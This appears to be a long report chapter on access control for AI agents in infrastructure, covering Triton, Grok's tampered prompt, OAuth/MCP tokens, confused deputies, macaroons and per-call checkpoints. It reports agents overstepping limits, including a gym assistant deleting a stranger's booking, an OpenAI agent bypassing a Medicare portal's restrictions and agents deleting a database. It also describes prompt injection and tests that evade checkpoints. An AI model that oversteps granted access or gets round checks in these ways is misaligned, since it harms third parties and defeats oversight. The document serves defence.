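The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute. The intruders entered the company's network, moved through the office and plant networks to the safety system and installed the malware, which they used in June and August. CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017) quotes FireEye's investigators as saying that the intruders had remote access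 to an engineering workstation for the safety system. Bugs in the malware then caused several controllers to detect an anomaly and shut the plant down, and the investigation of the shutdown exposed the attack.

Each controller had a physical key switch, which a remote intruder could not turn. According to ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017), a US government report, nobody can reprogram the controller unless the key is at "program" rather than "run" or "remote". Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) reports that the plant had left the key at "program" during normal operation, which left the controller open to reprogramming.

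In Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*, Kling, of the manufacturer Schneider Electric, blamed a series of missteps by the customer. He thought the position of the key was probably the most significant, and added that the safety system had been reachable from the company's business network. Schneider has an interest in blaming the customer, but Dragos independently reported the same key position and also concluded that the malware exploited no inherent vulnerability in the product. More than four years later, however, the FBI referred to a vulnerability in older controllers that Schneider addressed in June 2018, so the customer's mistakes may not have been the whole cause.

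The intruders very probably could not have installed their program if the key had been at "run". Turning it back afterwards would not have removed the program once it was installed. ICS-CERT does not call any of its recommended measures a complete solution, and it notes that some plants have to reprogram their safety systems fairly often. The FBI therefore also recommends regular audits of the keys and an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a switch is at "program". A deployer could do the same for an AI component by storing the live model on a device that accepts a new version only while somebody holds down a switch.

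### The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt

In May 2025, somebody made an unauthorised change to the prompt of a bot run by xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. The bot replies to users on the social network X. According to an xAI statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May and directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. The bot began to raise claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. The person who changed the prompt, apparently an insider, had got round xAI's review process for prompt changes.

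xAI reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised to add checks that stop employees from editing the prompt without review, set up constant monitoring, and publish its prompts on GitHub. This account comes from xAI, which did not name who made the change. The company had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Two such incidents in about three months suggest that xAI expected staff to follow the review process but its software did not enforce it.

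Grok later expressed doubt about the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* reports that the company attributed this to the same change. If the company is right, an edit about one subject changed answers about another, and a reviewer who tested only questions about South Africa would have missed it.

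Publishing prompts lets outsiders notice a bad one, but only after it has gone live and only if the published version is the one in use. A stronger remedy is for the live service to reject any prompt the review system has not signed. An insider would then have to take over the review system instead of bypassing it.

The table gives the likely effect of each control on the two cases. These are judgements, since neither company has published a full account of how the change was made.

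| Control | Triton | Grok's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor login | Might have stopped the intruders on their way to the safety system, depending on how they logged in | Probably nothing, if an employee used a valid account |
| Time-limited rights | Would have blocked reprogramming outside maintenance windows, if the controller enforced them | Would have blocked the change if no window was open at 3:15 a.m. |
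| Monitored jump host | One place to notice the intruders, if no other route existed | A record of who did it, but no barrier to an authorised user |
| Signed updates | Would have blocked the program, unless the intruders could also sign it | Would have blocked the prompt, if only reviewers could sign |
| Change approval | Little, since intruders ignore procedures that no machine enforces | Would have stopped it if the software had enforced the review |
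| Right to switch off AI features | Not relevant | No help to xAI; another company using Grok could have turned it off |

### Screened users and logged queries

Some AI components can cause harm just by answering the wrong person. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help both people who repair them and people who exploit them. A supplier can check who its customers are and what they want the model for, then give the full capability to those who pass and a more restricted version to everyone else.

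Suppose a company wants to use such a model to look for flaws in its plant's control-room software. The supplier might confirm that the company runs the plant, give two named employees access to the full version through multi-factor login, and log every query they send. Anyone else who asked the model how to break into that software would get a refusal.

Screening keeps a powerful tool away from most would-be attackers, but it also excludes honest unscreened users, such as a company too small to handle the application process. An intruder who steals an approved employee's account gets all of that employee's access. Screening controls only who can instruct the model, so the deployer still has to limit what the model itself can do.

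A deployer has the same problem on a smaller scale, since the maintenance agent can describe every pump and valve at the works. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging access to AI systems, tracking how much data each identity takes out, and checking prompts and outputs for information that should not leave the organization. NIST adds that unusual activity can be a sign that someone is trying to extract information about a model or its training data.

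If a planner normally asks the agent about 5 pieces of equipment a day, an account that asks about 200 in an afternoon is probably compiling an inventory, even though each question is ordinary. A cap of 30 a day would make this take a week, giving the log reviewer time to notice. An attacker who kept to 5 a day would need 40 days, but their usage would look the same as a planner's. The logs also contain equipment details and each employee's questions, so the works should restrict who can read them and delete them after a fixed period.

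### Urgent work

Engineers often object that controls like these will obstruct them when something breaks at night. The objection has support from CISA, which calls emergency access non-negotiable and warns against access controls so restrictive that they endanger safety or reliability. CISA also says formal change management in OT is almost always slower than patching in office IT.

People tend to evade slow controls, which is why CISA wants time-limited access to be granted promptly. Leaving a controller's key in the "program" position saves a walk to the cabinet before each change, which may be why the key at the petrochemical plant was in that position. Permanent shortcuts also create security risks. Dragos reports that projects on the older controllers typically contained two built-in accounts that guaranteed access in an emergency but that the owner could not control. A moderately skilled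 attacker could find and use them, and the manufacturer removed them from newer models.

Much urgent work does not require a change to the AI component. If the river water needs more chlorine at 2 a.m., the shift operator can enter a higher dose by hand, and the data engineer can correct the model later. The works can also make it easier to reduce the model's power than to increase it. One operator could switch the model off or return to the last approved version at once, while a wider band or a new model would need the full procedure. These arrangements depend on operators still knowing how to dose without the model, which takes practice.

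The objection is strongest when attackers are exploiting a flaw in a component that the deployer cannot do without. A hospital may not want to switch off its sepsis model for two weeks while it tests a repair. CISA recommends deciding in advance when a flaw that attackers already exploit justifies a faster patch, and keeping documentation and backups current so that staff can patch quickly and safely. The hospital might test the repair for two hours, have a second person approve it by telephone and complete the full review the next day. Such emergencies justify preparing a fast route for a few kinds of change, but not giving anyone permanent administrator rights. Staff should rehearse the fast route, because some will borrow a colleague's password if that is quicker.

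## Identity and delegated authority for AI components

When an AI agent works through a planner's account, the log attributes everything the agent does to the planner, just as it would if a colleague had borrowed the planner's password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, says that people commonly share their credentials with agents. It argues that each agent should instead have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

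### Why an agent needs its own account

Suppose the maintenance agent logs in to the maintenance system as the planner, and a work order is approved for the wrong pump. The log gives the planner's name, so nobody can tell whether the planner or the agent approved it. The works' access matrix lets the planner approve work orders and the agent only draft them, but the checkpoint treats the agent as the planner and lets it approve them too. If the agent starts to misbehave, an administrator can stop it only by locking the planner out as well.

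A service account shared by several programs is not much better. If a backup program, a reporting script and the agent all log in as "maintenance-service", that account must have all the permissions the three require, and closing it to stop the agent also stops the backups. If the agent has its own account, an administrator can set narrower limits for it than for any person, and can close the account without disrupting other work.

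Giving an agent an account does not make it answerable for what it does. Surace, quoted in Enterprise Security Tech, argues that every agent should have a human owner who approves what it can do and which systems it can access.

A program usually proves its identity with a cryptographic key. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs, as one possible method for agents. The paper leaves open whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. The works could do both by giving the agent a permanent name, which keeps the log readable, and credentials that expire within minutes.

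### From the planner's login to the log entry

OAuth is a standard that lets a person authorise a program to use a service on their behalf without giving it their password. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI agents to tools. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026, version of 28 July) builds on the draft of OAuth 2.1. The client is the program that runs the agent and sends its requests. The MCP server checks those requests before they reach a tool, and the authorisation server issues the access tokens that the client presents with them.

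Suppose the planner asks the agent to draft a work order for the leaking pump P-12. The request could go like this:

1. The client contacts the maintenance system's MCP server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply tells the client where to find the authorisation server and which scope it needs. A scope is a named permission, such as "draft orders".
2. The client prepares a request under its own client ID. It also generates a random secret and computes a fingerprint of it.
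3. The client opens the authorisation server's page in the planner's browser and sends the fingerprint, the scope and the address of the MCP server that the token is for. The planner logs in on that page, so the model never sees the password, and approves the request.
4. The authorisation server returns a one-time code through the browser. The client checks that the code came from the server it expected, then exchanges the code and the secret for an access token. A thief who intercepted only the code could not do this.
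5. The agent calls the drafting tool, and the client attaches the token. The MCP server checks that the token is genuine, has not expired, was issued for this server and covers this operation.
6. The server creates the draft and records the call.

The works decides what the log contains. A useful entry might read "10:04, maintenance agent, for planner 07, task P-12, draft order 4417, allowed". It includes both names because an investigator could not tell from the agent's name alone who had asked for the order, or from the planner's name alone whether the planner or the agent had acted, which is the same problem a shared account creates.

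Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens but sets no maximum lifetime. Their main benefit is that a leaked token soon stops working. An ordinary token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it. NIST warns that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database found its token in such a file. If that token had been valid for only ten minutes, it would very probably have expired before the agent found it.

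Binding the token to a private key protects it better, because a thief then needs both the token and the key. In September, NIST finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026).

Giving access tokens short lifetimes helps less if the client also holds a refresh token, which lets it obtain new access tokens without another login. A client with a 30-day refresh token effectively has 30 days of access, even if each access token lasts only ten minutes.

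Authorisation is also optional in the protocol, so an MCP server may perform none of these checks. The specification does not apply to tools that run on the user's computer and communicate directly with the client. These tools take their credentials from the local environment, where an agent may have the same access as the user.

Permissions can also accumulate during a session. If the agent later needs to email a contractor, the server refuses the call and returns an error identifying the missing scope. The client should then request a token with that scope and all the earlier ones. The agent keeps the permissions it still needs, but also those it no longer needs. Starting a new session for each task can limit this growth.

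### The confused deputy

Every check in this sequence can succeed while the agent does something the person asking has no right to do. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) described the general problem using the example of a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, but the directory also held the billing file.

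Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. That user had no permission to write to the file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked the compiler's permission, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had its own permission to write statistics and the user's permission to write output, but it had no way to specify which one it was using for a particular write. Hardy's remedy had the user give the compiler a capability, which names a file and carries permission to use it. A user who could not write to the billing file would not have had a capability for writing to it.

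The next few examples assume that the water works lets its maintenance agent change the chlorine dose during pump tests. A technician who isn't authorized to change doses asks the agent to hold the dose at 1.8 mg/L while he tests pump P-12. The checkpoint allows the agent's request because the agent is authorized to change doses. The technician may be honest and not know about the rule.

If 12 people can give the agent tasks, all 12 can change the dose through it, although the access matrix lists that permission only for the shift operator and the agent. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the same problem, in which the agent follows untrusted text using the authority of the person it is working for.

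MCP servers can also become confused deputies when they pass requests on to other services. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) reports that the July version turned lessons from such failures into requirements, including that a server must reject tokens issued for a different server. This rule would not stop the technician, because the agent's token is for the right server.

### The intersection rule

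The checkpoint has to consider what this agent may do for this person on this task. Let U be the set of operations the user may perform, A the set the agent may perform, and T the set the task needs. The effective permissions, E, have to lie within U, since otherwise people could use the agent to get round their own limits. They have to lie within A, or the agent would gain the powers of whoever instructed it. They also have to lie within T, or a question about one pump would give the agent access to everything else that it and the user may both do. The largest set that satisfies all three conditions is their intersection:

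E = U ∩ A ∩ T.

For the technician's pump test, the sets might be:

| Operation | Technician (U) | Agent (A) | Pump test (T) | Effective (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read P-12's history | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Read the dose | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Change the dose | no | yes | yes | no |
| Draft a work order | yes | yes | no | no |
| Close a work order | yes | no | no | no |

If the shift operator asks for the same test, U includes changing the dose, and so does E. The rule also works for ranges of values. If the operator may set the dose between 1 and 4 mg/L, the agent may set it between 1.8 and 2.2, and the test allows at most 2.0, then the agent can set it between 1.8 and 2.0 for that operator.

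The rule works only when an agent is acting for a logged-in user, and an agent that checks pumps at 3 a.m. may not be. The planner could sign a standing grant for the nightly check, with a list of permitted operations and an expiry date, but nobody would be there to notice if the agent misused it.

The intersection rule can also be too strict. Suppose a benefits clerk may not read tax records but needs to know whether a claimant's income is below the legal limit. An agent that may read those records could answer yes or no, but the rule forbids this because the clerk may not read them. The office can solve this by defining "check income against the legal limit" as a separate operation and permitting the clerk to use it. The operation must fix the limit, because a clerk who could choose it could find any income below £100,000 to the nearest pound with 17 yes-or-no questions.

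A more serious weakness is that the formula has no term for whoever wrote a planted instruction. If the agent reads a malicious service note while helping the shift operator, the note can still lead it to choose a bad dose between 1.8 and 2.0 mg/L. Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that information may influence an agent's decisions without giving the agent authority. The intersection rule prevents a note from giving the agent authority, since no note can add to E, but only a check on the content of the call could catch a harmful choice within E.

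### Tokens that can only be narrowed

An agent may give part of its task to a sub-agent, which also needs a token. If the agent passes on its own token unchanged, the sub-agent gets all the access that token grants. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that use macaroons, which are tokens whose holder can add restrictions but cannot remove them.

A macaroon relies on a keyed hash function H, which computes a fingerprint that nobody can reproduce without the key. The issuer has a secret key k and gives the token an identifier n. It computes a tag, t₀ = H(k, n), and sends the agent n and t₀. To add a restriction r₁, the agent uses the old tag as the key for a new one:

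t₁ = H(t₀, r₁).

It passes n, r₁ and t₁ to the sub-agent but keeps t₀. The sub-agent can add its own restriction in the same way, by computing t₂ = H(t₁, r₂). When a token arrives, the checkpoint recomputes the chain from k and the listed restrictions, then compares the result with the token's last tag. A program that received only t₂ cannot delete r₂, because it would need t₁, which it cannot compute from t₂.

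If P₀ is the original set of permissions and Rᵢ the set that restriction i allows, then after m restrictions the token permits

Pₘ = P₀ ∩ R₁ ∩ … ∩ Rₘ.

Each delegation step can narrow what a token allows but never widen it. Suppose the original token allows the agent to read records and draft orders for every pump. The agent restricts it to reading records for pump P-12 before giving it to a search sub-agent. An instruction planted in those records then cannot make the sub-agent draft an order with that token, however persuasive the instruction is.

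The mathematics does not restrict any other credential the sub-agent finds. The original permissions may also be too broad, especially if a language model chose them by matching the task description to a list of scopes, as in some of the systems that Zhou and Zhang review.

When a request passes through several services, a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server must never pass on the token it received. To call a second service, it must use a separate token from that service's authorisation server, so a token stolen from the second service cannot be used to access the first. The second token is not automatically narrower than the first, so whoever sets up the server has to request less access. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification that aims to carry information about the original authorisation from service to service so that authority can narrow at each step.

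### What happens to sub-agents when a grant ends

Suppose the planner cancels the P-12 task at 10:02, but a sub-agent has a token that is valid until 10:10. If the checkpoint verifies tokens without contacting the issuer, the sub-agent can continue for eight minutes. The checkpoint could instead confirm with the issuer before every call that the grant is still valid. That would remove most of the delay, but the agents would have to stop whenever the issuer was unavailable.

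The delay can be much longer if each agent can obtain a fresh token for the next. Suppose the main agent's ten-minute token expires at 10:10. At 10:09 the agent obtains a new ten-minute token for a sub-agent, and at 10:18 the sub-agent obtains another for a second sub-agent. The original ten-minute grant now lasts until 10:28. The works can prevent this by requiring that no token outlive the one it came from. Macaroons do this automatically, since a later restriction cannot extend an earlier expiry time.

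A sub-agent can receive authority from more than one person. Zhou and Zhang describe a design called VERA, which records delegations as a graph and withdraws individual links. A sub-agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent route still authorises it. If the planner's agent and the process engineer's agent share a search sub-agent, cancelling the planner's task removes one route, but the search sub-agent keeps its access through the other. A drafting sub-agent that worked only for the planner's agent loses its access.

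The shared sub-agent should then keep only the permissions that the engineer's route gives it. It should discard any data it read for the planner, because the engineer may not be allowed to see that data. Revocation does not undo completed work, so if the drafting sub-agent had already scheduled an email to a contractor, the mail system would have to check the grant again before sending it.

### Eight months in a cloud network

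Published evidence from working systems is scarce. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe et al., 2026) gives the most detailed account. It describes a system that governed more than 20 agents for eight months on the network of a major cloud provider with hundreds of data centres. All six authors work at Microsoft.

Each request carries a token from the person the agent is working for, the agent's own identity, and details of the task, such as the incident that prompted it. Effective access is the intersection of what these allow. The authorisation engine checks every tool call at five levels, any of which can refuse it:

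| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Platform | The requester must belong to a security group |
| Tool | The agent may use the network map but not the device tool |
| Function | It may read device details but not update settings |
| Parameter | It may not name a production environment |
| Context | It may act only during an active incident and on at most ten devices |

Agents can write to monitoring and corporate tools, but not to the core platform or network devices. When an agent identifies a repair that requires writing to either of those, it calls a playbook, which is a fixed sequence of steps that people have written, reviewed and tested. Agents also cannot start the procedure in which several people approve the riskiest operations.

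Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised writes, and the engine blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges. It refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. Decisions took 3.2 milliseconds on average, and 99% took no more than 8.1 milliseconds.

These results show that a large organisation can check agents' calls in this much detail without slowing them noticeably. They also show that the checks are needed, because agents regularly tried to use tools outside their scope, which the paper attributes to hallucinated capabilities. The checks most often refused calls because of their parameters. A system that checked only which tools and functions an agent could use would presumably have allowed many of those calls.

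The absence of unauthorised writes is weaker evidence than it seems. The policy denied agents the most dangerous writes from the start, so the result mainly indicates that the engine enforced its own rules. A harmful write that the rules permitted would not count as unauthorised, and one that bypassed the engine might have gone undetected. Even if the 47 blocked attempts were independent and typical, an engine that let through 6% of such attempts would have had about a 5% chance of blocking them all.

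The playbooks raise another problem because they run at the agent's request with permissions the agent lacks. Hardy's compiler went wrong under the same arrangement. It can be safe if each playbook does one narrow thing and checks its inputs, but a playbook that restarts any device it is given could do a lot of damage if the agent makes a mistake. The paper reports 1,474 playbook runs but not how many applied the wrong repair.

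There was also no comparison group of similar agents under ordinary role-based access, so nobody can tell how many unauthorised writes the design prevented. Refusals reportedly fell over time as the agents learned their boundaries, but staff may also have corrected the rules. The median time to change a policy fell from 5.3 days to 0.8 after the teams that owned each tool took over its rules in the fourth month, though some of that improvement could have come from practice.

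The paper's volume figures are hard to reconcile. It reports thousands of operations a day by agents and playbooks together, and 450 a day by agents alone, which would be about 109,000 over eight months. It also reports only 3,558 agent messages in a measurement period of unstated length. The figures may be consistent, since one message can lead to many operations, but an outsider cannot calculate a reliable failure rate from them. An independent test in which attackers tried to get past the engine would be more informative than another eight months without incidents.

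### NIST's unfinished project

NIST is trying to turn existing identity standards into practical instructions for agents. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) began in February 2026 with the concept paper by Booth and colleagues, which asked how to delegate authority to an agent and how to bind its actions to a person's approval. The paper drew more than 600 responses. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), by Booth and three co-authors, which NIST published in October, sets out ten design principles based partly on those responses.

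Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the principles, under which each agent should have an identity distinct from those of the people it works for. Investigators should be able to trace the agent to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. Stopping a confused deputy requires several of the principles together, including least privilege and access decisions that do not depend on a model's judgement. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

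The NCCoE's page for its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* project lists the status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.) The NCCoE plans to build working examples with commercial products and publish a practice guide.

The concept paper proposes examples from office work, security and software development, and excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. A water company would therefore have to adapt the eventual guide to its own equipment, and the guide would be little help when a contractor's agent requests access to the plant's records. In the meantime, the company can give each of its own agents a separate account and issue them tokens that expire within minutes, since the standards for both already exist.

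## Checking each action before it takes effect

A valid token identifies the caller and limits what it may request. The checkpoint then decides whether a particular call should go ahead at that moment, given the call's values and everything else the agent has done that day.

### The reference monitor

James Anderson's 1972 planning study for the US Air Force defined the classic form of this checkpoint, the reference monitor, and set three requirements for it. Every access to a protected resource must go through the monitor. The programs it controls must not be able to alter it. It must also be small enough for people to verify by analysis and testing.

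The argument that limited authority means limited harm assumes that the AI component can neither avoid nor alter the checkpoint. The requirement that the checkpoint be small gives a deployer some reason to believe this, because an engineer can read a hundred lines of rules in an afternoon, but nobody can tell what a language model will allow by reading it.

Zero-trust design, which does not trust a call just because it comes from inside the network, splits the checkpoint into two parts. A policy decision point checks each call against the rules, and a policy enforcement point lets the call through or blocks it. One decision point can serve every system at the water works, but each system needs its own enforcement point, because a call that reaches a system without passing through one is never checked.

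Both parts have to be outside the model. Muruaga (2026) argues in *Bounded Agents* that a line in a prompt such as "always ask before deleting" is no substitute for an enforcement point, since the model can ignore it, as Replit's agent ignored its user's warnings. Muruaga's design also refuses any action that it cannot log. Refusal is sensible for a change to the maintenance schedule but could be dangerous for a command to stop a pump, so the works should decide separately for each operation what happens when the checkpoint fails.

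### One rule and two calls

Suppose the works now lets the maintenance agent postpone routine servicing of its four main pumps, P-11 to P-14. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, write rules for agents in three parts: a trigger, a check and an enforcement. One of their examples pauses a bank transfer for the user's confirmation if the recipient is not a family member. A rule for the works in a similar form might be:

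```
rule      limit_deferral
trigger   the agent calls defer(pump, days)
check     days is at most 7
          and the pump has no open fault
enforce   allow if the check passes, otherwise refuse
```

The planner asks the agent to free a technician's time this week. The agent calls defer(P-14, 7). The checkpoint looks up P-14 in the fault records, finds no open faults, confirms that 7 is within the limit and allows the call. The agent then calls defer(P-12, 7). P-12 has a leak, so the checkpoint blocks the call and returns the reason. The agent can then suggest something else.

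The agent could not have changed the result by claiming that the leak had been repaired, because the checkpoint reads the fault record directly. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) takes the same approach with customer-service agents. Its gate accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's own claims. Anyone who can close a fault record can still get around the rule, so the agent must not have permission to close one.

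Each call that this rule allows is acceptable at the works when taken individually. The rule can still fail to prevent harm if its result is out of date when the action takes effect, if the action bypasses the check, or if several permitted calls cause damage together.

### Permissions that go stale

Suppose the checkpoint approves P-14's deferral at 9:00, but the call waits in a queue until the maintenance system updates its schedule at 17:00. At 11:00 an operator reports a fault on P-14. The works still postpones servicing the faulty pump, even though the checkpoint applied the rule correctly.

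The gap between checking a permission and using it is longest in systems that check permissions only at start-up. In a scenario from ASD's ACSC, an AI customer support agent keeps relying on stored authorisations after an attacker takes over a connected scheduling component. The attacker can then use the agent to reach account functions that should have required a new check for every request.

The remedy is to check again where the action takes effect, which here is in the maintenance system rather than the program that fills the queue. Retries are also a risk because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, a system may repeat an operation when it cannot tell whether the first attempt worked. If "defer by 7 days" runs twice, P-14 waits 14 days although neither call broke the limit. The works can avoid this by having the agent specify a new service date, which stays the same however many times the call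 runs.

### Authority that lapses with its evidence

A permission can also become unjustified while every record the checkpoint reads stays the same. Suppose the works lets the dosing model write doses between 1.8 and 2.2 mg/L because it performed well in a year of tests on water from the first river. If the works then switches to the second river, those tests no longer justify the permission, even though nobody has changed the model or the rule.

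Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes to tie authority to the evidence behind it. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if

Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, Xₜ),

where Xₜ is the current state of the system and its surroundings. The dosing model's test report is still valid, since it is genuine and recent. It no longer applies, because it describes different water. The authorisation system therefore withdraws permission to write doses and leaves the model with permission to advise. If the model passes new tests on the second river, it can regain its permission, up to a ceiling that the works has set.

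To deal with actions already in a queue, the system keeps a counter called the authority epoch, which goes up by one whenever the agent's effective authority changes. The system marks each approval with the current epoch. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under epoch 41. Before the order leaves the queue, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit and the epoch becomes 42. The enforcement point then rejects the order, which must go through the whole authorisation process again. Nobody edited a policy, so a system that withdrew approvals only after policy changes would have let the order through.

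Shajari tested this in controlled scenarios with a simulated broker, which shows that the mechanism can work in one domain. It protects the system only if someone lists the conditions that each test assumed. If nobody at the works recorded the water source as a condition of the dosing tests, the model would keep its authority after a switch to a different source. If the conditions are too sensitive, the system could remove that authority after every rainstorm and repeatedly hand dosing back to operators, sometimes at night.

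### Two Australian cases

A checkpoint can stop only the calls that pass through it. One version of Progent, a system that checks agents' tool calls, sits between the agent and its external tools. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Progent* that this version cannot protect tools built into the agent. The gap is even larger for the owner of a resource, because many of the agents that contact the resource belong to other people and may have no checkpoint at all.

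In August 2026 ABC News in Australia reported on a man, identified as Andrew, who had asked an AI assistant to book him a gym class. According to International Business Times UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, the assistant was OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, running on Anthropic's Claude. It first booked places months further ahead than the gym's rules allowed. Later, when Andrew was fourth in the queue for another class and asked whether he could move up, the assistant removed the member in first place. Andrew asked it to undo the removal, but it could not.

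The website showed members the booking limits, but the system underneath did not enforce them. It also failed to check whether a cancellation came from the member who had made the booking. Gulf News' *Who is responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* compares this to a common flaw called broken object level authorisation, in which a system does not check whether a user is allowed to change a particular record. The server needed to compare the booking's owner with the account making the request and refuse the request if they differed. A stronger login would not have fixed the flaw. This description of the flaw appears to rest largely on what the assistant told Andrew, and no official finding has confirmed it.

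The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes the case as an agent taking an unintended shortcut, and advises individuals to review and approve what their agents do. If Andrew had required his agent to get his consent before any cancellation, the other member would have kept their place. But the gym could not count on every customer to set such a rule, and a single check on its own server would have covered them all.

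In the second case, on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files behind the public statistics portal of Medicare, the Australian government's health insurance programme. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI had given the agent a research task about public spending on medicine, as part of an internal evaluation. The portal denied the agent some of the information it requested, and the agent bypassed the restrictions. OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August and told the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

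Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it found no evidence of access to patient records. The Australian government said in September that it would also examine why its own systems had not detected the breach. Neither had published technical details by then, so it is unclear which check failed or was missing. OpenAI's controls did not keep the agent out of the portal. The agency could not inspect or configure the agent, so it could improve only the portal's checks.

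A water company is in the same position when a contractor's agent connects to its records or a customer's agent connects to its billing site. The company has to check every request as if the sender had no controls.

### Four pumps deferred at once

Once a technician has repaired P-12, the works' rule allows the agent to defer servicing on any of the four pumps for a week. The rule does not prevent the agent from deferring all four in the same week, which might look like a good way to free a technician.

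Suppose a serviced pump has a 1% chance of failing in any week, and a pump overdue for service has a 5% chance. Pumps fail independently, and the town runs short of water if two or more fail. These figures are invented.

| Pumps overdue | Chance that two or more fail that week |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06% |
| One | 0.19% |
| All four | 1.40% |

Deferring one pump adds about 0.13 percentage points to that week's risk. Deferring one pump a week for four weeks would add about 0.51 points in total, but deferring all four in the same week adds 1.34 points, about 2.6 times as much. A check that examines one call at a time can't distinguish the two schedules, because the four calls are identical apart from the pump's name.

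A history rule takes earlier actions into account. The works can add the condition that no other pump is overdue, so after the agent has deferred P-14, the checkpoint refuses to let it defer P-11, P-12 or P-13 until a technician has serviced P-14. The agent could still defer P-14 again every week, and nobody would ever service it. The works can prevent this with a budget that allows each pump at most 7 days of deferral in any 90, so that the checkpoint refuses the second request for P-14.

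The checkpoint must keep its history of an agent's actions after a session ends. Muruaga tried 24 attack variants against a checkpoint that records what an agent has done. Only one succeeded, and it did so by spreading its actions over several sessions, because the checkpoint started each session with an empty history. An agent at the works could likewise defer maintenance on all four pumps by deferring one in each of four sessions. The maintenance schedule should therefore hold the record of deferrals. The checkpoint must also handle requests one at a time, or two sub-agents could make requests at the same moment and both find no pump overdue.

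Muruaga's own history rules mainly forbid pairs of action types, such as reading confidential files and sending external email in the same session. The paper proves that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome if three conditions hold. For each forbidden outcome, the list of forbidden pairs must include at least one pair that the outcome requires. The checkpoint must also decide on requests in sequence, and the list must not change during the session.

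The proof is sound, but the first condition is hard to meet. On InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test attacks, the complete list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed a single pair, 39.9% of those attempts succeeded. The list also does little against attacks that need only one permitted action, 60.4% of which succeeded even with the complete list. The lists are short, though, with 3 to 9 pairs for each type of work tested, so a deployer could review one with some care.

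History rules can require an earlier action as well as forbid one. *LEANGUARD* (2026) sorts agents' rule-breaking calls by type. It counts 411 calls made at the wrong point in a task, mostly because the agent had not yet authenticated the customer or read the record it was about to change.

### Fixed rules and AI judges

Every rule so far always returns the same decision for the same call and the same facts. The alternative is to have a second AI model read each proposed call and judge whether it fits the policy.

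| | Fixed rules | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Can express | Limits on names, values, order and totals | Whether a stated reason makes sense, or a message is misleading |
| Guarantees | The same decision for the same call and facts | Nothing about the next call; at best a known error rate on past ones |
| Typical error | Wrongly refuses or allows a whole class of calls that its author overlooked | Misjudges individual calls, sometimes because text in them persuades it |
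| Time per decision | Microseconds to milliseconds | Often seconds |

An AI judge could notice that the agent had deferred work on a pump "because the part is out of stock" when the stores record lists six. A fixed rule would catch this only if somebody had foreseen that excuse. But an AI judge cannot meet Anderson's requirement that people be able to verify the checkpoint, and if it reads the same service notes as the agent, an instruction planted in those notes can reach both.

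Judges can perform well. *Jev-Guard* (2026) tested one together with explicit scope rules. The agent completed 57 of 64 normal tasks. The researchers could assess 48 of the 64 attack tasks and found no policy violation in them. Jev-Guard's gate spent 1.33 seconds on review per normal task, compared with 4.80 for the judge. The agent completed 51 normal tasks with the gate, but the samples are too small to show a reliable difference in completion. Yu and colleagues rebuilt another system that uses a judge and found that the system lengthened simulations by 74% on average.

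Fixed rules are predictable but can still be wrong, as *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out. Yu and colleagues had a language model turn written policies into fixed rules and found many that were wrong. From the clause "authenticate the user before any action", the model produced a rule that blocked every tool until the user had authenticated. This included the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never use any tool. Automatic checks repaired or rejected about 37% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13% for a shop.

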